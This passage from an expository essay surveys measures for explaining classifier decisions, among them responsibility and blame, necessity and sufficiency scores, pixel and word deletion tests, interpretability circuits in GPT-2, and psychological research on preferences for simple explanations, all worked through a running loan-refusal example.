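| Bankruptcy (B) | no heavy debts, owning a home | 1/3 |

One can think of responsibility as a graded version of necessity, but unlike probabilities, the values can sum to more than 1. The six winning voters in the close election each have responsibility 1, for a total of 6. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives another example, in which one voter controls eight votes, a second controls three, and both back the winner. The first voter has responsibility 1 and the second has 1/2, since the three votes matter only if the first voter splits the eight evenly.

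Responsibility also ignores how likely the changes are. Renting and bankruptcy tie at 1/3, although 300 past applicants had the combination {U, S, R} and only five had {U, S, B}. Chockler and Halpern account for probability with a separate measure, *blame*, which is the responsibility an agent should expect an action to have, given what the agent knows. Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner and kill him. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows who. That marksman has responsibility 1 for the death and the other nine have 0, but all ten have blame 1/10.

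### Necessity as a share of the outcomes

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2022), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, think that Pearl's approach to necessity starts from the wrong idea. In logic, one can put "*x* is necessary for *y*" in two equivalent ways: wherever there is *y* there is *x*, and wherever *x* is missing *y* is missing. As probabilities, the two come apart. Pearl starts from the second, since he asks what happens without *x*. Watson and colleagues start from the first. For a property *c* of the input, which may combine several features, they define

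sufficiency = P(the model outputs *y* | the input has *c*)

necessity = P(the input has *c* | the model outputs *y*).

Statisticians will recognise precision and recall. Necessity is high when few routes to the outcome avoid *c*.

The bank refused between 300 and 423 past applicants, depending on how the groups in its data overlap. All the refused applicants had asked for unsecured loans, so U has a necessity of 1. But 900 applicants in total had asked for unsecured loans, so the sufficiency of U is below one half. The three AXps all have a sufficiency of 1 but differ in necessity. {U, S, R} accounts for at least 70% of the refusals, {U, D} for between 28% and 40%, and {U, S, B} for less than 2%.

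Watson and colleagues defend their choice with an example of 100 loan applicants, half of whom have a degree. The bank approves five of the 50 graduates and ten of the 50 others. Only a third of the successful applicants have a degree, so a degree is not very necessary for getting a loan. Yet 80% of the applicants without a degree are refused, and a measure based on that figure would make a degree look highly necessary. Watson and colleagues say the 80% instead measures how often lacking a degree is enough for a refusal.

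That seems right, but the 80% isn't Pearl's probability of necessity either. Pearl's measure concerns whether the five successful graduates would still have got their loans without a degree. This probability can't be determined from the table. By Tian and Pearl's bounds, it could be anything from 0 to 1, even if the degrees had been assigned at random. So the example shows that the two measures address different questions, not that Pearl's gives a wrong value. Pearl asks what would have happened in particular cases, while Watson and colleagues ask how much of an outcome a property accounts for. Miller's beetles raised the same ambiguity.

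Their program, LENS, needs a classifier, a distribution of inputs, a list of properties to consider, and the user's order of preference among them. The last item matters because two explanations can be equally sufficient without being equally useful. Their imaginary applicant, Anne, could get a loan either by saving more or by going to college, and she would much rather save. Pseudo-code in the conference version (2021) shows the steps:

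1. Draw a sample of inputs and run the model on them.
2. Go through the properties from the most to the least preferred, skipping any property if the program has already accepted one that the user prefers to it.
3. Accept a property if its sufficiency reaches a threshold τ.
4. Report the share of the outcomes that have at least one accepted property.

When the exact probabilities are known, the program returns every property that reaches the threshold τ, leaving out only those for which a preferable property also reaches it. When only a sample is available, it uses a statistical test that misses as few of these properties as possible for a fixed rate of false alarms. Raising τ makes each accepted property more reliable but leaves more of the outcomes unexplained.

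Watson and colleagues compared LENS with three other tools. SHAP scores each feature by its average contribution to the output. On credit and spam data, the feature sets LENS found preserved the prediction more often than the same number of SHAP's top features. On 100 inputs from the credit data, Anchors' rules fell short of a sufficiency threshold of 0.9 14% of the time, while LENS's never did. DiCE suggests changes that would reverse a decision, and LENS found less demanding ones for the vast majority of 50 inputs.

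LENS has an advantage in these tests because it searches directly for the quantities they measure. It also searches exhaustively, which is feasible only for a modest number of features. Watson and colleagues concede that LENS cannot handle images unless they are first reduced to a few meaningful parts. The team did this with the emails, treating the sender, the subject line and so on as single features.

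### A sufficient set can leave out half the evidence

Many models output a number and not just a class, so one can also measure how much that number changes. Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2024), in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, define two errors for a set *S* of features. Let f(*x*) be the model's output for the instance *x*. Let f_keep(*S*) be its average output when the features in *S* keep their values and the others vary at random, and let f_base be its average output when all the features vary at random.

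sufficiency error = |f(*x*) − f_keep(*S*)|

necessity error = |f_keep(everything except *S*) − f_base|

The first is small if *S* alone reproduces the output. The second is small if the output falls back to its average without *S*. A CXp requires less than this, since it only has to make some different decision possible.

In the loan example, let the output be 1 for a refusal and 0 for a loan, and let each feature be equally likely to be present or absent when it varies. The average output f_base is 11/32, or about 0.34. The set {U, D} has a sufficiency error of 0. If U and D vary and the other three features stay fixed, the bank refuses half the time, so the necessity error is 0.5 − 0.34 = 0.16. Adding the short credit history to the set lowers the necessity error to 0.03, because the debts and the credit history are alternative routes to a refusal, and a set that includes only one of them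 leaves the other in place.

A sufficient set and a necessary set must share at least one feature if both errors are at most ε, the sufficient set stays sufficient whatever one adds to it, and f(*x*) and f_base are more than 2ε apart. If the two sets shared no feature, the features outside the necessary set would include the whole sufficient set. Keeping only those features would put the output within ε of f(*x*), by sufficiency, and within ε of f_base, by necessity, which is impossible when the two values are more than 2ε apart. The duality between AXps and CXps rests on much the same argument.

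Bharti and colleagues then searched for small sets that minimise a weighted sum of the two errors, and compared them with sets that minimise only one error. In their most telling experiment, a neural network detected bleeding in brain scans. The sufficient sets marked one or two of the bleeds in a scan but never all. In one patient with bleeding in both frontal lobes, the set covered only the left side, because that was enough for the network to give its answer. The necessary sets included at least part of every bleed, and on these scans they were nearly the same as the sets that minimised the weighted sum.

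They found something similar with a network that decides whether a celebrity is smiling. The sufficient set was just the mouth. When a generative model replaced only the mouth, the new mouth was smiling too, presumably because the eyes and dimples still indicated a smile. The necessary set also included the eyes and dimples, and when the researchers regenerated the whole set, about half of the new faces had no smile.

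Popular tools for highlighting pixels often found sufficient sets in both experiments but failed to find small necessary ones. A doctor who relies on such a highlight may therefore see a correct reason for the network's answer but miss a second bleed that the network also detected.

Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, measured how much of an image each kind of explanation takes up. Their program, ReX, estimates each pixel's responsibility and reveals pixels in that order on a blank background until the network gives its original label. On average across three networks, about 4% of the image was enough. But sufficient pixels can produce the right label with very low confidence. For one photograph of a washbasin, the confidence was 0.04, against 0.6 for the whole picture. Kelly and Chockler therefore also looked for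 sets of pixels that reproduce the label with the original confidence and whose removal changes the label. These took up about 53% of the image.

The choice of tool also matters. When Kelly and Chockler revealed pixels in the order given by Grad-CAM, a popular tool that uses a network's internal signals, about 5% of the image was enough for one network and about 60% for another. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) scores a sufficient set by its size, giving a set of *n* pixels a "sufficient responsibility" of 1/*n*. An explanation can therefore score very well even when the network is barely confident in it.

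### Deleting words and masking pixels

Researchers who work on text often use two similar tests, which the ERASER benchmark popularised in 2020. Each explanation is a selection of words. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop in the model's confidence from deleting those words, so a large drop is good. *Sufficiency* is the drop from deleting everything else, so a small drop is good. Suppose a model is 90% confident that a review is positive, and the explanation is the word "wonderful". If the model is 85% confident when given only that word, and 30% confident when given the review without it, comprehensiveness is 60 points and sufficiency is 5.

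A text with words missing looks unlike anything in the model's training data. Confidence may fall because the model has lost its evidence or because the input has become gibberish, and the test does not distinguish between the two. Masked images have the same problem. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) acknowledges that virtually every altered image that ReX produces lies outside the training distribution. Networks can behave oddly on such images. Kelly and Chockler found a set of pixels that was sufficient for "ladybug", but when they revealed a few more pixels of the same ladybug, the network relabelled it as a young newt.

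Replacing words instead of deleting them helps only if the replacement is neutral. Watson and colleagues studied a model that rates film reviews and planned to use the standard placeholder for unknown words. But the model treated the placeholder as positive, so for a review that the model had called positive they used the word "plate" instead. Ribeiro and colleagues replaced parts of a dog photograph with parts of other pictures, which produced beagles under water and beagles with human bodies. They call these images unrealistic, but still find it informative that the network labelled them "beagle" with high confidence. Strange inputs are reasonable for finding out what the network ignores, though they don't show how much a feature matters in ordinary photographs.

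A better remedy is to fill the gaps with plausible content, as Bharti and colleagues did with the faces. This requires a good generative model of the data, and the model's errors affect the result. Plausible filling also changes what the test measures, because a smiling face without its mouth usually gets a smiling mouth back. The result then depends on what the rest of the face reveals about the mouth, as well as on what the network does with each part.

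Whether a message is toxic often depends on more than particular words, and meaningful altered versions are hard to write. In *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025) therefore question a language model about its reasons instead of altering the message. They first ask the model for a verdict and a list of reasons. If the verdict was "toxic", they show it one reason at a time and ask whether that reason is enough. If it was "not toxic", they leave out one reason at a time and ask whether the verdict needs more support. Four models, with up to 70 billion parameters, gave plausible reasons at first but did poorly at staying consistent with them under questioning.

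This test measures whether a model's statements agree with each other. A model could pass it by giving reasons that had no influence on its verdict. The test also assumes that any one sign of toxicity is enough to make a message toxic, so it would penalize a model for the defensible view that several mild signs can add up to a toxic message.

### Circuits and their backups

The same questions arise about the inner parts of a network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how neural networks compute their outputs, often explain a behaviour by a *circuit*, a subset of the network's components that supposedly performs the task. The usual tests for circuits go back to *Interpretability in the Wild*, a 2022 study by Kevin Wang and colleagues. They studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink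 to". The right answer is "Mary", and they measured the model's performance by how much higher it scored "Mary" than "John". They proposed a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which are components that copy information from one position in the text to another. To remove a component, they replaced its output with its average output over other sentences.

Let F be the average score, M the full model and C the circuit. They set three criteria:

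- *Faithfulness*: the circuit alone should do about as well as the full model, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- *Completeness*: for every set K of components in the circuit, removing K should have about the same effect on the circuit as on the full model, so |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small.
- *Minimality*: for every component in the circuit, there should be some set K such that removing the component as well as K makes a large difference.

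The full model's score averaged 3.56, and the circuit came within 0.46 of that, or 87% of the full score. Faithfulness is a form of sufficiency and has the same weakness. Three heads in the circuit do most of the copying of the name "Mary" into the answer. When Wang and colleagues removed all three from the model, they expected the score to collapse, but it fell by only about 5%. Other heads, which had contributed little until then, took over the copying.

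A circuit without these backup heads could still be faithful, because it would reproduce the model's normal behaviour, but it would not be complete. Removing the three main heads would severely impair the circuit but barely affect the model. Anyone who relied on the circuit to switch off the behaviour would fail, just as the loan applicant fails by paying off the debts. Wang and colleagues therefore included eight backup heads. The minimality criterion allows this because it tests a component after removing others, much as Chockler and Halpern do when they assign responsibility. A test that removed one head at a time from the intact model would have excluded the backups.

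A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so nobody tests completeness on all of them. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, subsets of heads with the same function, and subsets found by searching for the worst case. The search found some subsets for which the circuit and the model still behaved quite differently, so even the larger circuit was incomplete.

MIB, a benchmark that Aaron Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, splits faithfulness into a score for how well a circuit performs the task and a score for how closely it matches the full model. The distinction matters because two of the heads in Wang's circuit push against the right answer, so leaving them out can make a circuit better at the task but a worse description of the model. MIB also scores methods across circuits of many sizes, so that a result doesn't depend on one arbitrary cut-off.

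Passing such tests doesn't establish that an explanation is the right one. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe two research groups that studied how networks perform the same algorithmic task. Both groups' explanations looked valid, but they proposed incompatible mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare four interpretability methods against criteria from the philosophy of science, and consider *compact proofs* especially promising.

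A compact proof uses an explanation of a network to prove that the network's accuracy is at least some value. Running the network on every possible input would prove this without any understanding, but would take an enormous amount of computation. An explanation that captures the mechanism shortens the proof by letting it skip most of the cases. If the explanation is wrong or leaves out something important, the proof can guarantee only a low accuracy. Jason Gross and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 with small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. They found that more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees, but that small unexplained errors in different parts of a network compound and weaken the result. Unlike sampling, these proofs give certainty, but about the network's accuracy across a whole task rather than the reason for a single decision.

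## Is the shorter explanation the better one?

The bank can explain its refusal by citing two features that guarantee it, the unsecured loan and the heavy debts, or by citing three that do. Iser's list includes a preference for minimal explanations, which seems to favour the two, but "minimal" and "simple" can refer to different measures. Computer scientists usually call an explanation minimal if removing any feature would make it invalid, and sometimes only if no other valid explanation has fewer features. Psychologists measure simplicity by counting all the causes an explanation mentions, or only those it leaves unexplained. An explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another.

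### Nothing to remove, or nothing shorter

An explanation is subset-minimal if removing any part of it would make it invalid. It is cardinality-minimal if no valid explanation has fewer parts. The refusal has three AXps: {U, D}, {U, S, R} and {U, S, B}. All three are subset-minimal, as every AXp is by definition, but only {U, D} is cardinality-minimal.

Removing features one at a time always produces an AXp, but not always the shortest one. Suppose a program starts with all five of the applicant's features and first removes the debts. The other four still guarantee the refusal, so the debts stay out. It then removes the renting, because the bankruptcy can take its place, and ends with {U, S, B}. Removing the bankruptcy, the renting and the credit history instead, in that order, would have left {U, D}. A good order depends on which features matter, which, as Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues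 (2026) point out in *FAME*, is what the explanation was supposed to reveal.

Finding the shortest explanation can also take far more computation. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) studies random forests, which decide by a majority vote among many decision trees. Checking that a set of features guarantees the forest's decision is already hard, because the program has to make sure that no setting of the other features would change the decision. To find out whether any set of at most *k* features guarantees the decision, the program has to search through the candidate sets and solve that hard problem for each. Audemard and colleagues prove that this question belongs to a class of problems that most computer scientists believe to be harder than checking a single set.

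A single decision tree might seem to need no such work, since one can read off the conditions on the path that the instance took. But these paths can contain redundant conditions. The bank could implement its rule as a tree that asks these questions:

1. Is the loan unsecured? If not, lend.
2. Is the credit history short?
3. Are the debts heavy? If so, refuse.
4. If the credit history is short and the debts are not heavy, does the applicant rent or have a recent bankruptcy? If so, refuse.
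5. Otherwise, lend.

Our applicant's path is "unsecured loan, short credit history, heavy debts". The credit history is redundant because, whether it is short or not, the tree checks debts and refuses the loan if they are heavy. Audemard and colleagues note that a path can contain arbitrarily many more features than a sufficient reason for the same decision. For a single tree, a program can remove the surplus features quickly, so displaying the raw path saves little time.

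### Cheryl's three symptoms

The value of searching for the shortest explanation depends partly on whether people prefer short ones. Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence, which Iser cites for both minimality and generality, predicts that they do. Miller summarises the theory as seven principles about how explanations relate to a person's existing beliefs. An explanation has to cohere with the thing it explains, and people accept it more readily if it is consistent with their beliefs. Other things being equal, an explanation is better if it cites fewer causes or explains more events.

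The psychologists Read and Marcus-Newhall tested these last two claims in 1993. In one of their stories, Cheryl has gained weight, feels tired and has an upset stomach. Some participants read an explanation for only one symptom: she has stopped exercising, has mononucleosis, or has a stomach virus. Others read all three explanations together, and a third group read that Cheryl is pregnant, which explains all the symptoms. Participants rated pregnancy significantly higher than the three causes together, both as a good explanation and as a probable one. They also preferred explanations that covered more of the symptoms.

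Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, objects that comparing pregnancy with the three causes together doesn't separate the number of causes from probability, even though both explanations account for the same symptoms. Suppose that the three conditions are independent and each has a probability of one in ten. All three then occur together with a probability of one in a thousand, so pregnancy could be a hundred times rarer than any one of them and still be as likely as the combination. Read and Marcus-Newhall had asked people how probable each condition was. When Lombrozo multiplied the estimates, the combination came out less probable than the single cause in every story, so participants could have chosen by probability alone.

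### How much evidence it takes to give up the simpler explanation

Lombrozo invented some diseases to test which explanations people find satisfying. Treda, an alien on the planet Zorg, has sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms, Morad's disease causes only the sore minttels, and a Humel infection causes only the spots. Among participants who weren't told how common the diseases were, 96% chose Tritchet's syndrome alone as the most satisfying explanation. When asked why, 39% said that one disease was more likely than two, another 39% said that one disease was enough to account for the symptoms, and 17% appealed to simplicity itself.

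In the next experiment, Lombrozo told 144 students how many of Zorg's 750 aliens had each disease. The disease that caused both symptoms always affected 50. In one version the other two affected 268 and 280, so that about 100 aliens would have both if the diseases were independent:

268/750 × 280/750 × 750 ≈ 100.

Having the two diseases was therefore twice as likely as having the single disease. Lombrozo used eight such versions, ranging from odds of 15 to 1 in favour of the single disease to odds of 10 to 1 against it. Fewer students chose the single disease as it became less likely, but more than a third still did at 10 to 1 against.

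The students' choices fitted a calculation that used the frequencies correctly but started with a bias of about 4 to 1 towards the single disease, though this estimate is considerably uncertain (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6). When the two diseases were twice as likely as the single one, for example, the odds still favoured the single disease by 2 to 1, so the calculation predicts that two thirds of students would choose it. The two diseases had to be about four times as likely before half the students chose them.

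This figure describes the group and assumes that the share of people who choose an explanation matches its probability. A person who always picked the likelier explanation would instead switch as soon as the odds passed 1 to 1. Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to explain the students' choices. Lombrozo also gave them a problem that required combining two probabilities, and the 69% who solved it were not significantly more likely than the others to choose the two diseases.

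Participants stopped preferring the simpler explanation when Lombrozo made it clear that the two-disease explanation was more probable. In a 1994 study by Lagnado, participants who knew the probability of having both diseases also chose the more likely explanation. But they were only 20 graduate students in computer science, and each saw several versions of the problem, which made its purpose rather obvious. People thus seem to use simplicity as a substitute for a probability they haven't worked out. This can distort what they remember. In another of Lombrozo's experiments, participants saw test results for individual aliens instead of totals, and those who settled on a simple but unlikely explanation later overestimated how common its disease had been.

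### Counting only the unexplained causes

Lombrozo counted every cause in an explanation. In *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, Pacer and Lombrozo asked whether people do the same. Suppose Billy is tired and losing weight because of insomnia and a poor appetite. One explanation is that depression caused both the insomnia and the poor appetite. Another is that they arose independently. The first explanation has three causes but leaves only the depression unexplained. The second has two causes and leaves both unexplained.

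In an alien version of this case, 83% of participants chose the explanation with three causes. They may again have guessed that two diseases rarely occur together by chance. But Pacer and Lombrozo also tested a case in which one disease could lead to a second, which then caused the symptoms. Including the first disease added a cause without changing the number of unexplained causes, and 44% of participants, close to half, chose the explanation that included it. If participants had wanted as few causes as possible, they would have chosen the explanation with fewer causes in both cases.

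A larger experiment showed participants 120 aliens and which diseases each had. In the comparison case, participants' choices followed the disease frequencies. In the case with a common cause, people again favoured the explanation with fewer unexplained causes more strongly than the frequencies justified, as if they had initially given it a 69% probability. About half of the recruits in each experiment failed checks of whether they understood the instructions, so the results apply only to people who read fairly carefully.

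Applying this to a classifier requires information the classifier doesn't contain. Suppose our applicant has a short credit history and rents a home because they moved to the country last year. {U, S, R} has one more feature than {U, D}, but the move accounts for both S and R. If nothing accounts for the debts or the choice of loan, both explanations leave two causes unexplained. A program can't detect this by counting features, because the bank's rule doesn't include how an applicant came to have them.

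### When people prefer more causes

*Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* notes that other experiments found people sometimes prefer complexity. Some psychologists asked people to rate everyday explanations from an internet forum. The explanations that appealed to more separate causes got higher ratings. The researchers then wrote pairs of answers to questions such as why China's population kept growing under the one-child policy. One answer said the policy exempted rural families and ethnic minorities. The other said people were living longer and wealthy couples could afford the fines. Readers generally gave higher ratings to a text that simply joined the two answers.

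Much of this conflict disappears if we separate two components of an explanation's probability. Given an effect, the probability that certain causes produced it is proportional to

P(the causes are present) × P(the effect occurs, given those causes).

Adding a cause cannot raise the first factor, but it may raise the second. On Zorg the second factor is already 1, because each disease always produces its symptoms, so an extra disease can only make the explanation less probable. Readers of the answers about China were judging a text and probably took its claims as true, so the first factor hardly mattered to them, and more causes made the outcome seem more inevitable. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) consider a similar possibility, that people use simplicity to guess both factors when uncertain about them.

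The distinction does not account for everything. Lombrozo's participants knew how common each disease was and still leaned towards the single one. The joined answers were also longer and more detailed than their parts, so readers may have rewarded the extra information and not the number of causes. The arrangement of the causes matters too. *Causal Structure and Probability Information* compared several arrangements with 544 adults:

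- When one cause competed with two to explain two independent effects, the preference for the simple explanation was strongest.
- When one cause competed with two that were jointly enough for a single effect, the preference was modest.
- Under another arrangement, it reversed.

Most of the evidence for simplicity comes from the first arrangement, which *Inside Ockham's Razor* describes as the usual set-up in this research. In a typical puzzle, a clock has several faults, which could all have come from one defect or each from a separate defect. But a loan refusal is a single effect. Given that the loan is unsecured, choosing between {U, D} and {U, S, R} means choosing between the debts and a pair of features that are jointly enough. This resembles the second arrangement, where the preference for simplicity was modest.

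The bank knows that its applicant has all five features, so it doesn't have to guess which causes are present. Both AXps also guarantee the refusal. Both factors in the formula are therefore 1 for {U, D} and for {U, S, R}, so the shorter explanation is no more probable than the longer one. Its only remaining advantage is that it takes less effort to read, which matters more when the alternatives are longer than three features.

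### How long minimal explanations are

In *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) computed AXps for models that add up the outputs of many small decision trees. They explained 100 decisions for each of the two classes in four standard data sets. Their program removed features one at a time, so shorter AXps may exist in some cases.

| Data set | Features | Average AXp length, by class | Average length with a confidence guarantee, by class |
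| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telescope signals | 10 | 6.5 and 3.5 | 8.4 and 5.3 |
| Incomes | 14 | 7.4 and 4.9 | 9.9 and 6.7 |
| Mushrooms | 22 | 3.2 and 3.3 | 6.1 and 8.0 |
| Spam | 57 | 12.5 and 13.3 | 18.5 and 19.1 |

People usually mention only one or two causes. An explanation that lists three features of a mushroom is still manageable, but one that lists thirteen word frequencies and similar measurements for an email is probably too long, even though removing any of them would break the guarantee.

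Explanations of image classifiers need far more features. Boumazouza and colleagues compared their own program with an existing one on networks that read handwritten digits and traffic signs. The irreducible explanations averaged between about 114 and 338 features, depending on the network and the program. They also guarantee less than an ordinary AXp, because they hold only for very small changes to the remaining pixels. The number of features doesn't show how easy an explanation is to understand, because people don't read pixels one by one. A person may easily take in 114 pixels that form the stroke of a 7, but if the pixels are scattered across the image, the explanation is useless to most people, however minimal it is.

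Grouping features, as Watson and colleagues did with emails, shortens the list without weakening the guarantee, but makes each item less specific. If the explanation lists only the subject line, the reader can't tell which word in it mattered.

### What a shorter explanation gives up

We can also shorten an explanation by letting it guarantee less. The probabilistic explanations of Arenas and colleagues allow a certain share of exceptions. For our applicant, {U} alone is enough if we only require the bank to refuse at least two thirds of the possible combinations that include an unsecured loan, since it refuses 11 of the 16. This explanation is one feature shorter than {U, D}, but it is a poor guide to the bank's past decisions, because the bank lent to most past applicants who asked for unsecured loans.

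A short AXp can also be weak, because it guarantees the class but not the model's confidence. In one class of the spam data, the model was 92% confident on average, but the AXps guaranteed only 52%, so the model's confidence could be barely above 50% for some emails with the same listed features. Chagas and colleagues therefore required every instance covered by the explanation to keep at least 75% of the original prediction score, from which the model calculates its confidence. This raised the guaranteed confidence to 89% and lengthened the average explanation from 13 features to 19. The last column of the table gives the lengths under this requirement.

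A stronger guarantee didn't always need more features. When Chagas and colleagues asked only for some improvement in the guarantee, they found one without lengthening the explanation in 1% to 34% of cases, depending on the data set and the class. This counts against Boumazouza and colleagues' view that size is the only way to compare explanations that guarantee the decision, and that a smaller one is "strictly better". Two explanations of the same size can differ a good deal in how much confidence they guarantee.

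Audemard and colleagues keep the guarantee but drop the rule against superfluous features. They define a *majoritary reason* as a set of features that by itself makes more than half of a forest's trees vote for the decision, and that would no longer do so if any feature were removed. A program can check this quickly because it can check each tree separately, but the set may contain features the forest as a whole doesn't need. In the orchid example, fragrant flowers and sympodial growth are enough for a yes, but every majoritary reason has three features. Two of the forest's three trees vote yes for any plant with those two features, but they aren't the same two for every plant, so the two features don't guarantee a yes from any particular pair of trees.

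In theory, majoritary reasons can be arbitrarily longer than sufficient reasons. In the experiments, however, sufficient reasons were slightly longer than majoritary reasons, and much longer than the shortest majoritary reasons that a solver found in the time available. Sufficient reasons can be longer even though they contain no superfluous features, which majoritary reasons may, because a program that removes features until no remaining feature can be removed often stops early, as the one that ended with {U, S, B} did.

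A feature can also be superfluous for the guarantee and still be worth mentioning. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* rejects Halpern and Pearl's rule that an explanation may have no superfluous part, and the bank's decision tree gives a reason to agree. The short credit history on the applicant's path is redundant, but an applicant who hears only {U, D} may pay off the debts and still be refused. The applicant needs both lower debts and a longer credit history to get an unsecured loan from this bank without buying a home, and the full path includes both factors.

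## How many cases should an explanation cover?

The bank in the loan example has refused at least 300 people, and it might prefer an explanation that fits many of them to one that fits only a few. Iser calls this preference generality and cites Thagard and Woodward for it, but neither was writing about how many people an explanation fits. Thagard's principle concerns how many facts an explanation accounts for in a single case, such as how many of Cheryl's symptoms. Woodward's standard is whether a cause would still have had its effect in different circumstances, and an explanation that fits many cases can still do badly by it.

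### Suzy's rock and Suzy's nose

Woodward's *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* (2006) opens with an example in which Suzy throws a large rock at a glass bottle and the bottle shatters. Philosophers usually concentrate on the fact that the bottle would have survived if the rock hadn't hit it. Woodward is more interested in the fact that the bottle shatters if the rock does hit it. This is trivially true of what actually happened, but we can ask how much could have been different without making it false. Suzy could have thrown a little later, or the rock and the bottle could both have been ten feet to the right. Woodward calls the causal claim insensitive because the bottle would still have shattered.

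Now suppose that Suzy throws nothing, but Billy has promised to hit the bottle with a rock if and only if she scratches her nose. She scratches it, Billy throws, and the bottle shatters. The bottle would have survived without the scratch, just as it would have survived without the rock. But the scratch would not have broken the bottle if Billy had been away or had made no promise. Woodward thinks this is partly why it is puzzling to hear that the bottle broke because Suzy scratched her nose. Mentioning the promise and the throw removes the puzzle, because each step in the chain is less sensitive than the whole chain.

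Woodward gives more weight to changes in the circumstances that depart only slightly from what actually happened, or that people regard as important. Insensitivity therefore resembles Pearl's probability of sufficiency, which weighs circumstances by how likely they are. In the loan example, heavy debts lead to a refusal whenever the loan is unsecured. A bankruptcy makes the difference only if the applicant also has a short credit history, owns a home and has no heavy debts, so its effect is more sensitive to the circumstances.

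The number of people an explanation fits is separate from whether it still holds when other conditions change. The Brains Blog's *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* gives the example of Samantha, who is illiterate because she lives in a deeply racist society that denies an education to people with dark skin. One could explain her illiteracy by the genes for her skin colour. That explanation would fit everyone in her position, perhaps millions of people, but it would stop working as soon as the schools let them in. Conversely, the combination {U, S, B} guarantees a refusal whatever the applicant's other features, but only five of the bank's thousand past applicants had it.

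Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, use "stability" for what Woodward calls insensitivity, and they distinguish two ways of increasing it. Suppose Mary went bungee-jumping and has a gene that makes people take risks. "The gene causes risk-taking" is broader than "the gene causes bungee-jumping", because the second claim holds only for people who can afford bungee-jumping and live near a place that offers it, while the first holds in all those circumstances and many others. They add that the claim about bungee-jumping would still be the worse explanation even if everyone with the gene happened to live where bungee-jumping was the easiest risk to take, so that both claims were equally reliable in practice.

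Their other example is that high cholesterol causes heart disease only if it is the low-density kind. The claim "high low-density cholesterol causes heart disease" holds in exactly the same circumstances as the claim about cholesterol in general, so it isn't broader. But it is more stable because it states the condition it depends on, a virtue Blanchard and colleagues call "guidance."

AXps become stable in the same way as the claim about low-density cholesterol, by adding a condition. Heavy debts lead to a refusal only if the loan is unsecured, so the AXp includes both conditions. The second condition makes the explanation hold whatever the other features are, but it also excludes everyone with heavy debts who pledged property. Making an explanation less sensitive can therefore reduce its coverage.

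People seem to care about stability itself. Vasilyeva, Blanchard and Lombrozo (2018) contrast mutations in the gene BRCA1, which cause breast cancer without help from background factors, with mutations in another gene, whose influence on alcoholism depends on social status. Participants were more willing to accept causal and explanatory claims about stable relationships than about unstable ones, even when the average strength was the same. A second experiment showed that this wasn't because the stable relationships applied to more actual cases. A third suggested that people may regard stable relationships as better guides to action.

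### Two ways to count applicants

The coverage of an explanation *E* in a set of instances *X* consists of the instances in *X* that have every feature value in *E*. *X* can be the feature space or a data set, and for the refused loan this choice changes the winner:

| AXp | Instances covered in the feature space (of 32) | Past applicants covered (of 1,000) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {U, D} | 8 | 120 |
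| {U, S, R} | 4 | 300 |
| {U, S, B} | 4 | 5 |

In the feature space, each yes-or-no feature that an explanation fixes halves its coverage, so the shortest explanation covers the most cases. Among past applicants, {U, S, R} covers the most by a wide margin because many people with short credit histories rent their homes and ask for unsecured loans.

Counting over the feature space is useful for learning how the rule treats every possible applicant, and counting past applicants is useful for learning whom the bank has mostly been turning away. But the count of past applicants depends on who applies as well as on the rule. If the bank advertised to students, the coverage of {U, S, R} would probably rise although the rule hadn't changed.

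High coverage alone also doesn't make an explanation good. The single feature U covers 900 past applicants, more than any of the AXps, but the bank lent to most of them. An explanation that mentions no features at all covers everybody. Takemura and Inoue (2024), in *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods*, therefore measure coverage together with precision when they compare rules that explain individual predictions. They note that the two conflict, since specialised rules are better for accuracy and general ones for explainability. Preferring higher coverage makes sense only among explanations that already meet some standard of sufficiency.

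### Removing redundant explanations

Cooper and Amgoud compare explanations by coverage without counting cases. They prefer one explanation to another only if it covers every case the other covers and at least one more. In one of their examples, a classifier outputs 1 if a person is a woman or is pregnant. For a pregnant woman there are two AXps, "woman" and "pregnant". The example assumes that only women can be pregnant, so "woman" covers everyone "pregnant" covers, plus the women who aren't pregnant. Cooper and Amgoud therefore discard "pregnant" as redundant.

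They also show that excluding impossible instances is not enough, and can even add explanations. For the classifier that clears patients for a drug unless they are pregnant, excluding pregnant men made "man" a second explanation for clearing a man. Comparing coverage removes it, because "man" covers only the men, while "not pregnant" covers all the men and many of the women. "Not pregnant" is then in every remaining explanation again, which is correct because pregnancy is all the classifier checks.

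The number of redundant explanations can be enormous. Cooper and Amgoud construct a family of cases that can be pictured as an exam with 20 questions, which candidates pass by getting at least 10 right. The feature space includes the 20 answers and the result, but the classifier uses only the result. If a candidate got everything right, any ten answers are enough to guarantee the classifier's decision, but nine are not. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten answers from twenty, and each set of ten is a separate explanation once we exclude impossible instances. The explanation "passed" covers every candidate that any of these sets covers, so it is the only one left after the comparison.

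Cooper and Amgoud define a coverage-based explanation of a decision about *x* as a set *E* of feature values that meets three conditions:

1. *x* has all the values in *E*.
2. Every possible instance with those values gets the same decision as *x*.
3. No other set that meets the first two conditions has a coverage that includes all of *E*'s coverage and more.

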